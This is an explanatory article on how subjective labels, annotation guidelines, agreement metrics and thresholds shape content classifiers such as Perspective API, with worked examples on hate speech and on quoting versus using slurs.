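# Specifying what a content classifier should learn: subjective labels, labelling guidelines and the models they produce

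## What a content classifier is trained to predict

A content classifier is a model that decides whether a text, an image or a conversation falls into a category such as hate speech, harassment or sexual content. Newspapers use classifiers on reader comments, social platforms use them on posts, and companies that build language models use them to filter training text and to check what the finished models write. Some categories are easy to recognise, but many are harder. People who read the same comment in good faith disagree about whether it is hateful, so a platform that wants to remove hate speech first has to define the term.

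Most classifiers learn from examples. Annotators, usually paid workers and sometimes language models, label thousands or millions of texts, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. The training target is whatever the labels record, because the procedure has no other access to whether a text is hateful. If annotators marked every comment that contains a rude word, the model learns to find rude words, even if its developers call the output "hatefulness".

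Before training a classifier, the developer begins with a construct, meaning the idea that the classifier should measure, and defines it in writing. A guideline turns the definition into instructions for annotators, who more or less follow them and produce individual labels. The developer then combines these into one label per text. The trained model returns a score, and somebody picks the threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, counts seven decisions between defining hate and combining the labels, including where to collect the texts and whom to hire as annotators.

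### One comment under three definitions

A woman commenting on a news report might write that a man on the bus called her brother a racist slur, spell the word out in quotation marks, and add that nobody should have to put up with that. Philosophers of language would say that she mentions the slur but does not use it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to content classifiers.

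The comment is positive under the definition "contains offensive language" because it contains the slur. It is negative under "attacks a person for a protected characteristic", such as race, religion or disability, because the only attack is one that the writer reports and rejects. Readers will disagree about its label under "would make people leave the discussion". Some members of the group that the slur targets would rather not see the word at all, even in a rebuke, while others might stay because someone objected. The text alone is not enough to determine which reaction is more likely, and the answer may differ between a sports forum and a support group.

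Definitions based on readers' reactions have long been used in practice. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored comments for toxicity since 2017. Its *How it Works* page defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and they found 241 research papers that use or study it. Jigsaw is now about to close the service. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the company commits to running it until 31 December 2026 and rules out direct help with migration.

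The wording of the definition varied. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, annotators rated comments from "very toxic" to "very healthy", with "toxic" meaning likely to make *you* leave; the public page uses *someone* instead of *you*. An annotator can answer the first version from her own feelings, but to answer the second she has to predict how other people would react. A person who would happily stay in a thread that contains the bus comment may still expect others to leave, and so honestly answer the two versions differently.

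### From the guideline to the threshold

Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, the post that launched the service, already used the looser definition, describing scores as similarity to comments that people had called toxic "or" likely to make someone leave. The bus comment is not rude, so it fails the stricter test, but under the looser one an annotator could mark it as toxic if they expected even one reader to leave.

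Labels also depend on what annotators can see. Jigsaw collected labels for Civil Comments, a large public set of comments from news sites. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, the annotators could not see the comment that a reply was answering. This makes little difference for the bus comment, which includes its own context. But a reply that consists only of the quoted slur and the word "Really?" is a rebuke if the previous writer used the slur, and an annotator who sees only the reply cannot tell whether that happened.

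Suppose ten annotators label the bus comment and four call it toxic. A developer who keeps only the majority label records "not toxic" and loses the four dissenting votes, while one who keeps the share of annotators who called it toxic records 0.4. Perspective used the share, and Bhandari explains that three votes out of ten gave a training target of 0.3. The targets were often coarse, because most comments in Civil Comments had between three and ten raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, and with three raters the share can take only four values.

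A trained model may depart from the definition even where the definition is clear. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of short test cases whose correct labels hardly anyone disputes. It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at its members for belonging to it. In 173 of the cases the writer denounces hate by quoting it, much as in the bus comment, so the correct label is "not hateful". When the researchers tested Perspective's identity-attack score in December 2020, with a cutoff of 50%, it labelled only 15.6% of these cases correctly. Jigsaw described that attribute as covering hateful comments that target someone for their identity, so the fault lay in a step after the definition. Outsiders cannot tell which step, because Jigsaw left the annotators and the labelling procedure largely undocumented.

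Gligorić and colleagues found much lower error rates on replies to hate that human experts had written. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them and its identity-attack score 21%, against 8.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The amount of quotation probably explains much of the difference from HateCheck. A HateCheck case repeats a whole hateful phrase and adds a few words, whereas the expert replies shared, on average, a run of about three and a half words with the statement they answered.

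Two engineering details could also have changed the result, even with the same definition. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so the score for a comment that opens with a long quotation and then condemns it would not have reflected the condemnation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored the same prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

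Sources disagree about what the resulting score means. According to text that a GitHub user seems to have copied from Perspective's documentation, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. Both accounts may be right about different stages of the process. The model learned from the share of annotators who found each comment toxic, but Jigsaw later rescaled its output, and users receive only the rescaled scores, which no longer match those shares.

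The threshold is set last, often by someone who had no part in the earlier steps. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for publishers' comment sections, rejects comments that score above 0.8 unless the publisher changes the setting. Researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without reporting it. A comment with a toxicity score of 0.75 would appear on a site that kept Coral's default but count as toxic in a study of that site that used 0.7.

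### Measuring agreement and error

Developers check individual labels by giving the same texts to several annotators and comparing the answers. The obvious measure is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which two annotators gave the same answer, but it overstates how consistent they are when the category is rare. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 posts for a violation.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
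|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| A says no | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

They agree on 85 posts, or 85%. But two people who say no this often would agree on most posts without reading any. If A says yes 12% of the time and B 13%, independently of each other, they both say yes with probability 0.12 × 0.13 and both say no with probability 0.88 × 0.87. That makes an expected agreement of 0.78. Kappa (κ) is the part of the remaining room that the annotators actually cover:

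κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. The low figure here fits what a moderator would care about, since A and B both flagged only 5 of the 20 posts that either flagged. But κ also depends on how common violations are. If A and B had differed on 15 posts out of 100 in a set where about half the posts were violations, expected agreement would be close to 0.5 and κ about 0.70. Comparing κ between datasets in which violations are not equally common is therefore risky. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales.

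Real data show the same divergence. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked 20 people whether they personally found each of 200 Twitter posts hateful. Average agreement was 73.9%, and a multi-annotator version of κ was 0.20.

Raw percentages also make models look better than they are. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. About 59% were reclaimed, so always answering "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority, measured by κ, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30.

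The table of A and B can also describe a classifier, if A's answers are the labels and B's are the model's output. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 5 out of 13, or 38%. Recall, the share of violations found, is 5 out of 12, or 42%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.40. Accuracy is still 85%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 88%.

Unlike F1, ROC AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. The two measures can differ widely. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, on several datasets. On ToxiGen, a set of largely machine-written posts in which the hate is implicit, Perspective had a ROC AUC of 82.9% and an F1 of 55.5%.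 The published error rates imply that this F1 averages the hateful and harmless classes; for the hateful posts alone it would be about 39%. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others. Its ranking was fairly good, but its threshold was much too high for this material.

A good ROC AUC does not help a site that has chosen a bad threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which introduced several bias measures built on ROC AUC, also cautions that results can still differ from one threshold to the next.

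### Reliable labels can measure the wrong thing

All of these figures compare one set of answers with another, so they measure reliability, which is whether annotators agree, rather than validity, which is whether the label measures the construct. Annotators given a list of slurs and told to mark any text that contains one would reach a κ near 1, and every one of them would mark the bus comment. Their labels would measure offensive vocabulary well but hate speech poorly. If annotators barely agree, their labels cannot be a good measure of one fixed property of the text, though they may be an excellent record of what the annotators think.

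Perspective's definition had a validity problem because it tied toxicity to people leaving, which nobody observed. Annotators guessed which comments would drive people away, and they could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so some toxic content evidently keeps readers around.

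This objection applies even when benchmark scores are high. In the 2025 audit, Perspective reached a ROC AUC of 97.2% on Civil Comments, but those labels came from Jigsaw's own annotation, so the score mainly shows that the model had learned Jigsaw's scheme. On tweets by members of the US Congress that people had coded for political incivility, Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Political incivility is a different construct from toxicity, and changing the threshold does not make a toxicity score measure it.

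### Three meanings of "learnable"

Researchers and platforms both ask whether a subjective label "can be learned", but they often mean different things. They may mean whether a model can predict the majority's label. The bus comment got four votes out of ten for "toxic", so the right answer in this sense is "not toxic", and a model's score doesn't improve if it also predicts that opinion was divided. Accuracy, F1 and ROC AUC usually measure success in this sense, and disagreement among annotators limits how high they can go.

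The question may also be whether a model can predict the spread of opinion, or the opinion of one person. If 40% of annotators call a comment toxic, the right answer is 0.4 for the first task and the chosen annotator's own label for the second. A low κ is no obstacle in principle. The share of yes votes among several hundred annotators can be stable even when pairs of annotators agree poorly, much as a pollster can forecast a close election although voters disagree. Röttger and colleagues (2021) describe models that learn from such shares, known as soft labels, and others that learn each annotator's judgements separately. Both need descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own opinion.

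A platform with a written policy usually wants a model that applies the policy. If the rule forbids attacks on people for a protected characteristic, the bus comment is allowed, even if nine in ten annotators find it toxic. The labels for such a model come from prescriptive labelling, in which annotators apply the rule whether or not they agree with it. The test cases have to include comments like the bus comment, whose vocabulary suggests a different label from the one the rule requires, because a model that simply flags slurs will be right most of the time in a dataset where most comments that contain slurs are attacks.

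## Choosing whose judgement the label records

A developer has to decide whether the labels will record annotators' own opinions or how annotators apply a rule. Röttger and colleagues, who named these two approaches descriptive and prescriptive labelling, argue that developers should choose between them before collecting any data, because data collected for one purpose are poorly suited to the other.

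Descriptive labels are in effect a survey of what annotators believe, so they show which texts people disagree about. They are hard to use for training a model to behave in one particular way, because nobody has specified what that way is. Prescriptive labels are suited to that purpose, but they don't show what annotators believe.

The choice also determines how to interpret disagreement between annotators. When two annotators apply the same rule and reach different answers, either one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and the developer can correct either problem. When two annotators give their opinions, both may have answered properly, or one may have misread the comment, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) likewise separates texts that have several plausible readings from errors caused by misunderstanding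 or drifting attention. Low agreement, such as a κ of 0.2, is a defect in prescriptive data but may be what the developer wanted to find out from descriptive data.

### Data from developers who never chose

Much of the existing data fits neither approach. For example, a developer might ask annotators whether each post is hate speech, give them a one-line definition and keep the majority's answer. Röttger and colleagues call this an "undesirable middle ground". The data has too few annotators per text to serve as a survey, and the annotators apply no consistent standard. In their experiment, annotators who received only a short definition agreed with each other as little as those who gave their personal opinion.

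Interviews with nine crowd workers help to explain this. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked the workers to talk through their decisions as they labelled tweets. One said he would follow a definition of hate speech if he were given one, but would otherwise ask himself what he thinks hate speech is. Another assumed the client was paying partly for his experience. A third avoided subjective answers because clients can refuse to pay for them. If these three workers labelled the same post without a definition, a majority vote would combine two personal opinions with a guess about what the client wanted.

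People who reuse such data can rarely tell whose opinions went into it. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, 48 datasets settle disagreements by simple majority. More than half of the datasets, 78, do not report annotators' demographics, and only three report their political leanings.

### How much the annotators change the labels

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest survey of this kind, in which 17,280 people in the United States each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each of the 107,620 comments got five ratings, and all five matched on only 15% of comments. The researchers had picked many comments from the range where a pilot had found the most disagreement, so a random sample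 would divide people less.

Their best-known result is that, among comments Perspective scored as at least 90% likely to be toxic, the median participant rating reached "moderately toxic" for only 51%. A rating of "slightly toxic" counted as disagreement with Perspective. Differences of opinion among participants explain only part of this gap. The researchers also read the 100 comments that Perspective had most overrated, and 82% of them contained profanity that participants did not mind. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, which is an ordinary classifier error, since every rater called the comment not at all toxic.

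The survey also found that, holding other traits constant, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic, which would raise a 30% chance to 41%. The factor was 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content and 1.84 for people to whom religion was very important. People who had seen others targeted had lower odds, by a factor of 0.78. Men and women did not differ significantly, nor did conservatives and liberals.

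Annotators' politics matter more once the content is specific. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but insulted no group. The participants also completed a scale of racist beliefs, which covers denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. People who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.51) and less racist (r = −0.57). The scale therefore accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators in their average racism ratings. Conservatives also gave the anti-Black posts lower ratings than liberals did, and found the swearing more offensive.

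Annotators' race made less difference. On average, Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly. Röttger and colleagues nonetheless cite this study, along with an earlier one, as showing that non-Black annotators rate such language as more toxic.

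Sap and colleagues had used only fifteen hand-picked posts, so they repeated the study with 571 posts from existing datasets and 173 annotators, six to a post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Perspective's scores for those posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high in racist beliefs (r = 0.29) than with the ratings of those who scored low (r = 0.17). The difference just missed conventional statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot.

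Hettiachchi and colleagues found that right-leaning annotators flagged more tweets for misogyny than left-leaning ones, although the results above suggest they would flag less of everything except swearing. Before the interviews, they asked 109 other crowd workers to label 140 tweets directed at seven public figures, 50 of which experts had judged hateful. Each worker answered yes or no for 15 tweets and then sorted another 15 into kinds of hate speech. In the yes-or-no round, right-leaning workers flagged 41.5% of tweets and left-leaning workers 28.9%. Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, roughly the belief that women need protecting, also flagged more.

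Left-leaning workers matched the experts on 70.3% of tweets, against 62.6% for those on the right and 57.5% for those in the centre, while men and women matched them about equally often. The researchers call this match "accuracy", which treats the experts' standard as correct. The measure also favours workers who flag few tweets, because someone who always answered no would have matched the experts on 64% of the 140 tweets.

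### Averages hide the differences on single comments

Newer analyses cast doubt on broad statements about identity. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets, including Kumar's, with a statistical model that allows for some annotators being stricter in general and some texts being worse than others. In the two datasets they analysed whole, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. The remaining effects came mostly from features of the text and a few combinations of annotator and text. For example, older annotators' ratings depended more on the presence of hateful words. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets. The method pushes small effects towards zero, so identity may still matter a little on average, but odds from a single survey such as Kumar's are a weak basis for predicting how a group will label other material.

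Groups of raters can disagree sharply about individual comments even when their overall tendencies are nearly identical. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave the same 25,500 news comments to three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Each comment got five ratings from each pool. The odds that a rater from the third pool called a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of an LGBTQ rater, and did not differ significantly from those of an African American rater. Yet on about 12% of comments, the average rating of either identity pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, in both directions about equally.

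Some of these gaps are due to chance, since each pool has only five raters, but the largest disagreements make sense once you read the comments. One commenter remarked that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the five in the third pool did. Another commenter sarcastically predicted that people would call a man who had shot two police officers mentally ill rather than a terrorist because he was white. All five raters in the third pool called this comment toxic, and none of the African American raters did.

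The differences carried over into classifiers. Goyal and colleagues trained one model on each pool's labels for the same comments. On HateCheck, the LGBTQ pool's model had a ROC AUC of 79%, the third pool's 75% and the African American pool's 71%. On Civil Comments the order was reversed, with the African American pool's model at 91%, the third pool's at 90% and the LGBTQ pool's at 87%.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, explain how groups can differ widely on single comments but only slightly on average. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, pooling the two comments makes the sexes look alike. The researchers therefore checked whether the ratings of each comment formed separate peaks and whether splitting the annotators by group removed them. Gender and race consistently explained part of the division across four datasets, including Kumar's,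 where gender had shown no significant effect on average.

### The argument for keeping every opinion

Perspectivism is the view that many labelling tasks have no single right answer, and that a dataset should therefore keep each annotator's label. Its supporters argue from results like those above. If disagreement follows from who people are and what they believe, it contains information about who objects to a text and why, which a majority vote discards. The vote also overrules the smaller group whenever opinion divides along group lines. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) therefore presents learning from disagreement as a way to avoid suppressing minority perspectives. Weak perspectivists collect several perspectives during labelling but may still accept a single answer, while strong perspectivists also want the model's output to express several perspectives.

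A platform, however, must either remove a comment or leave it up. A moderator who knows that 40% of annotators find the bus comment toxic still has to decide what to do with it. If the platform removes whatever more than 30% of annotators find toxic, that threshold is a policy that nobody has had to defend. Rating a comment toxic also does not imply wanting it removed. Kumar and colleagues found that 30% of participants would not have removed any of the comments they saw, though a tenth of those people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

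Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule makes the chosen belief visible, so that people can review it and object. A user whose comment is removed can argue that it does not break the rule, or that the rule is wrong, but has little basis for disputing a poll of five strangers. Users have this advantage only if the rule is published. The paper mentions in a footnote that the 300 pages of guidelines Facebook's moderators were using in 2021 became public only through a whistleblower.

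A written rule is still somebody's perspective, as perspectivists can reply, and writing it down does not make it neutral. Prescriptive labelling can accept this because it needs only an agreed rule, not a true definition of hate. The serious dispute is over who gets to write that rule. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) observes that the boundary between tasks with one correct answer and tasks without one is poorly defined, since annotators disagree even about parts of speech and medical diagnoses. A developer who has a rule does not need to settle where that boundary lies. "Does this break rule 4?" has a single answer, at least where rule 4 is clear, even if "Is this hateful?" does not.

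### When the targeted group is small

Suppose a comment contains a coded insult that every member of one group recognises and nobody else does, and that 5% of annotators belong to the group. If the developer picks five annotators at random, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of them belongs to the group. A majority flags the comment as toxic only if at least three of the five are members, which happens about once in 860 draws. Hiring more annotators at random makes that majority even less likely.

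The perspectivists diagnose the problem correctly here, but keeping the individual labels does not solve it. With many annotators, the share of "toxic" votes settles near 0.05, which is also what the developer would see if one annotator in twenty had clicked the wrong button. To tell disagreement from error, the developer has to know who the dissenters are and have enough of them. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough to trace a division to groups, but their measure requires at least three people from a group. Twenty annotators drawn at random would include at least three members of this group only about 8% of the time, so the developer has to recruit members deliberately.

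*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts, mostly machine-written, that each mentioned one of eight groups, among them Muslims, Latinos and women. Three members of the mentioned group and three outsiders rated each post, and members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. For most groups, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none than missed harm that members saw, such as a coded insult. For posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm. Raters judged whether a post would be toxic *to the targeted group*, so outsiders were predicting other people's reactions, which members were better placed to know.

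Suvarna and colleagues then treated the members' ratings as the correct labels and trained classifiers on them. This is a sensible way to protect the group, but the labels no longer record everyone's opinion. They follow the developer's unwritten standard that only members' opinions count. Using only their ratings can also repeat the original problem on a smaller scale. If members split 60 to 40 over a reclaimed slur, a majority vote among them discards the minority's view. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, objects that comparing members with outsiders hides differences among members, as if all people of colour experienced hate in the same way.

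A written rule can do better or worse than any of these votes. If it names the coded insult, outsiders can flag the insult as reliably as members can, and the group gets full protection however few of its members work as annotators. If the people writing the rule have never heard of the insult, they will leave it out, and annotators who belong to the group will have to label the comment acceptable like everyone else. The labels then agree perfectly, and even the 5% of dissent disappears from the data. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge this risk when marginalised people have no part in writing the guideline. The best remedy for a platform is probably to use both kinds of labelling in turn, first asking members and outsiders for their opinions on a sample of posts, then writing the rule with the posts they disagree about in view.

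### Deciding by use

Opinion research needs descriptive labels. The researcher first names the population whose views matter, then recruits dozens or hundreds of its members per text and keeps every answer. Kumar chose five ratings per comment after a pilot in which five raters usually came within 10% of the share that ten would give. Five ratings are adequate for estimating an overall share but useless for comparing groups within one comment. It also helps to ask annotators about their attitudes, since in Sap's study annotators' racist beliefs predicted their ratings of anti-Black posts much better than their race did.

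Enforcing a policy requires prescriptive labels, so annotators' opinions should inform the drafting of the policy rather than the labels. Recruiting a varied group of annotators is still worthwhile, because every guideline has gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement.

A user's own filter is the one case in which disagreements between users don't have to be settled, because each user can have a different result. Kumar and colleagues tested a simple version that uses Perspective's scores for everyone but sets a separate threshold for each person for hiding comments. Accuracy rose from 37% with one common threshold to 68% with personal ones, which they report as an 86% improvement. The low baseline makes the gain look large, since a filter that did the exact opposite of the common one would have been right 63% of the time. The researchers also seem to have tested each threshold on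 the same 20 ratings they used to choose it, which would overstate its accuracy. Thresholds for whole demographic groups helped far less. The best, by age, improved accuracy by about a fifth, and those by politics or LGBTQ+ identity did not improve it at all. A personal filter therefore has to learn from the individual user, because demographic data are a poor substitute.

When the goal is to comply with the law, the legislature and courts have already chosen the standard, and annotators have to apply it whatever they think of it. Crowd workers may bring a different standard with them. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed one who had learned from earlier tasks to expect a call to violence in "true hate speech", and who referred to American law to explain what people may say. Under another country's law, an insult may be enough for an offence. The guideline therefore has to set out the elements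 of the offence separately for each jurisdiction. Even long legal definitions leave room for interpretation, so some texts will have to go to a lawyer.

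## Writing guidelines that different people apply alike

A developer who has chosen prescriptive labelling needs a guideline that two strangers, reading it separately, will apply to the same post with the same result. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) call such a policy deterministic in *CoPE*. They wrote deterministic policies at Zentropi, a moderation company, to train a classifier that reads both the policy and the post. Each policy has four parts: a definition of the harm, a list of what breaks the rule, a list of exceptions, and examples of borderline cases.

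The definition states what the rule is about, but annotators usually need the two lists to decide a hard case. The exceptions matter most for posts like the bus comment. Examples are useful only near the boundary, because annotators would label obvious hate correctly without them.

### Deciding how much the definition covers

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) draws on law and social science to split the definition of hate speech into five decisions. The developer first lists the protected groups. A classifier that supports Belgian law would include groups defined by language, which Dutch law leaves out. The developer then decides whether attacks on a socially dominant group count always, never, or only when they are severe. The third decision is whether the label should depend on who is speaking. A rule may exempt people who reclaim a slur for their own group,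 or treat a chief executive's remark about female engineers as more serious than a stranger's.

The fourth decision concerns how the text refers to the group. Khurana and colleagues require at least a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. "They should lock you up!" is hostile, but it isn't hate speech under their criteria, even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group. Adding a slur for that group makes it hate speech, because the slur links the threat to the person's group membership. Lastly, the developer decides which possible consequences count. Incitement to violence or hatred is standard, while insults to a group and incitement to discrimination are optional.

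A developer can leave any of these open on purpose, for instance to find out which groups people regard as targets, but many seem to have left some open without noticing. Khurana and colleagues reviewed 20 English datasets and found that all but two name their target groups, but 14 do not specify what kind of reference to the group they require, and none takes the speaker into account.

The bus comment mentions a protected group and contains a slur, so an annotator given only those two criteria would call it hate speech. To get the answer most people would want, the developer has to add a criterion about what the speaker is doing with the slur, or what the comment might lead to. Even a complete set of criteria leaves questions of degree. Incitement to violence could cover both "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!", and borderline examples are probably the easiest way to show annotators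 where the line is.

### A vague rule rewritten

As an example of a vague rule, Chakrabarti and colleagues give "prohibit offensive content about protected groups". Two conscientious annotators could apply it to the bus comment and disagree. One would remove the comment because the slur is offensive and refers to a racial group. The other would keep it because the comment is about a man's behaviour, and the only offensive word in it is his. Nothing in the rule makes either of them wrong. A more precise version might look like this:

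| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Definition | A post breaks this rule if its writer attacks a person or group for their race, ethnicity, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. |
| Breaks the rule | Calling for violence against such a group, or for its exclusion. Describing its members as inferior or subhuman. Using a slur for the group to address or describe someone. |
| Does not break the rule | Quoting or reporting another person's slur or attack, unless the writer endorses it. Criticising a religion's teachings without attacking its followers. |
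| Borderline examples | The writer reports that a man called her brother a slur, and objects: allowed. The writer reports the same event and adds that the man had a point: violation. A reply contains only a quoted slur and the word "Really?": allowed, because nothing in the text endorses the slur. |

An annotator who applies this rule to the bus comment finds the slur, checks whether the writer herself uses it to describe someone, sees that she is quoting, and looks for an endorsement. There isn't one, so the annotator labels the comment as allowed.

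A precise rule can still be the wrong one. "Any post that spells out a racial slur breaks this rule, whoever writes it and why" is even easier to apply, but it bans the bus comment. A support group for victims of racist abuse might prefer that rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues say their training method worked the same whether or not a policy was wise, as long as it was clear, but a platform needs its policy to be both.

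### How much the detail helps

To measure the effect of a detailed guideline, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group gave their personal opinions. The other two answered whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. One of these two groups could open a detailed guideline through a link, and the other saw only a one-sentence definition much like HateCheck's.

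| What annotators received | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The posts were harder than average, since all 200 were ones on which three annotators had split two to one in an older dataset. The published figures imply that the more common answer made up about 80% of the labels in the two groups without a detailed guideline and 83% in the group with one. Agreement expected by chance was therefore similar in all three groups, so how often annotators said yes doesn't explain the differences in κ.

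The prompt for the group with the detailed guideline also told annotators to disregard their feelings, while the prompt for the group with the short definition, as printed in the paper, did not. That instruction may explain some of the gap in agreement, but it is unlikely to have raised κ from 0.15 to 0.78 by itself. The experiment also tested only one guideline, and it measured whether annotators agreed with each other, not whether they had read the guideline correctly.

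An earlier study found that a short definition does little to improve agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 tweets from a German collection about refugees. 25 participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is tolerable.

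People who read the definition seem to have kept judging by their own sense of hate speech. The shares of participants who called each tweet hate speech with and without the definition were strongly correlated (r = 0.895). Röttger and colleagues found something similar. The posts that divided their opinion group did not differ systematically from those that divided their short-definition group.

The one clear effect of Twitter's definition was that participants who saw it wanted to ban more of the tweets, 32.6% against 17.6% for those who did not see it. Those who saw it also gave the same answer to the hate speech question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases. The definition is worded as a prohibition, beginning "You may not", so they probably took the two questions to be the same.

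Expertise helped only a little. Ross and five colleagues all knew the usual definitions, but when they labelled the full collection of 541 tweets, two people to a tweet, alpha was 0.38. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports somewhat better agreement, with a κ of 0.50 for sorting tweets from several languages and countries into hateful, offensive and neutral. That figure isn't strictly comparable with Röttger's 0.78, because it covers three labels instead of two, but it suggests that 0.78 on disputed posts is unusually high.

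### What the law leaves to judgement

Using a statute as a guideline tests whether detail is enough to make a guideline work well. In *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, Korre (2025) asked three people with training in law or criminology to read the hate speech laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom and decide whether 100 tweets were prosecutable under each. Crowd workers had already labelled all the tweets as hateful towards women or immigrants. The three annotators' work took about ten hours, including three spent studying the laws.

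Average κ between pairs of experts was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for British law. The three experts disagreed on 48 of the 100 tweets under Greek law and on 33 under each of the other two laws. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet could incite violence, which is hard to judge without context.

One of the disputed tweets read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought a call for deportation did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered the tweet's date, the political climate and the US-Mexico border wall, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre does not treat either reading as an error and concludes that the task needed clear instructions on whether to use background knowledge.

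A guideline can provide that instruction in a sentence. Writing a guideline that settles how likely a tweet is to incite violence is much harder. A statute can leave such questions open because a judge will hear evidence on them, and the losing side may appeal. Annotators have only the text of the post and a few seconds to judge it, so a developer who copies the statute into a guideline is asking them to decide a question that the legislature left to the courts.

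### Intent

Platform rules often depend on what the author meant. Under its guidelines as of May 2024, Instagram might allow hate speech if people shared it to challenge it or raise awareness, and it asked them to make that intent clear. The writer of the bus comment makes the intent clear, but someone who posts only the quoted slur and expects followers to understand the disapproval does not.

Annotators cannot observe intent, and researchers often give them little information to infer it from. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 papers that introduce datasets of online abuse. Twenty mention intent when describing the labelling, and 15 gave annotators context such as the surrounding conversation. Only three did both and also asked annotators to identify the target.

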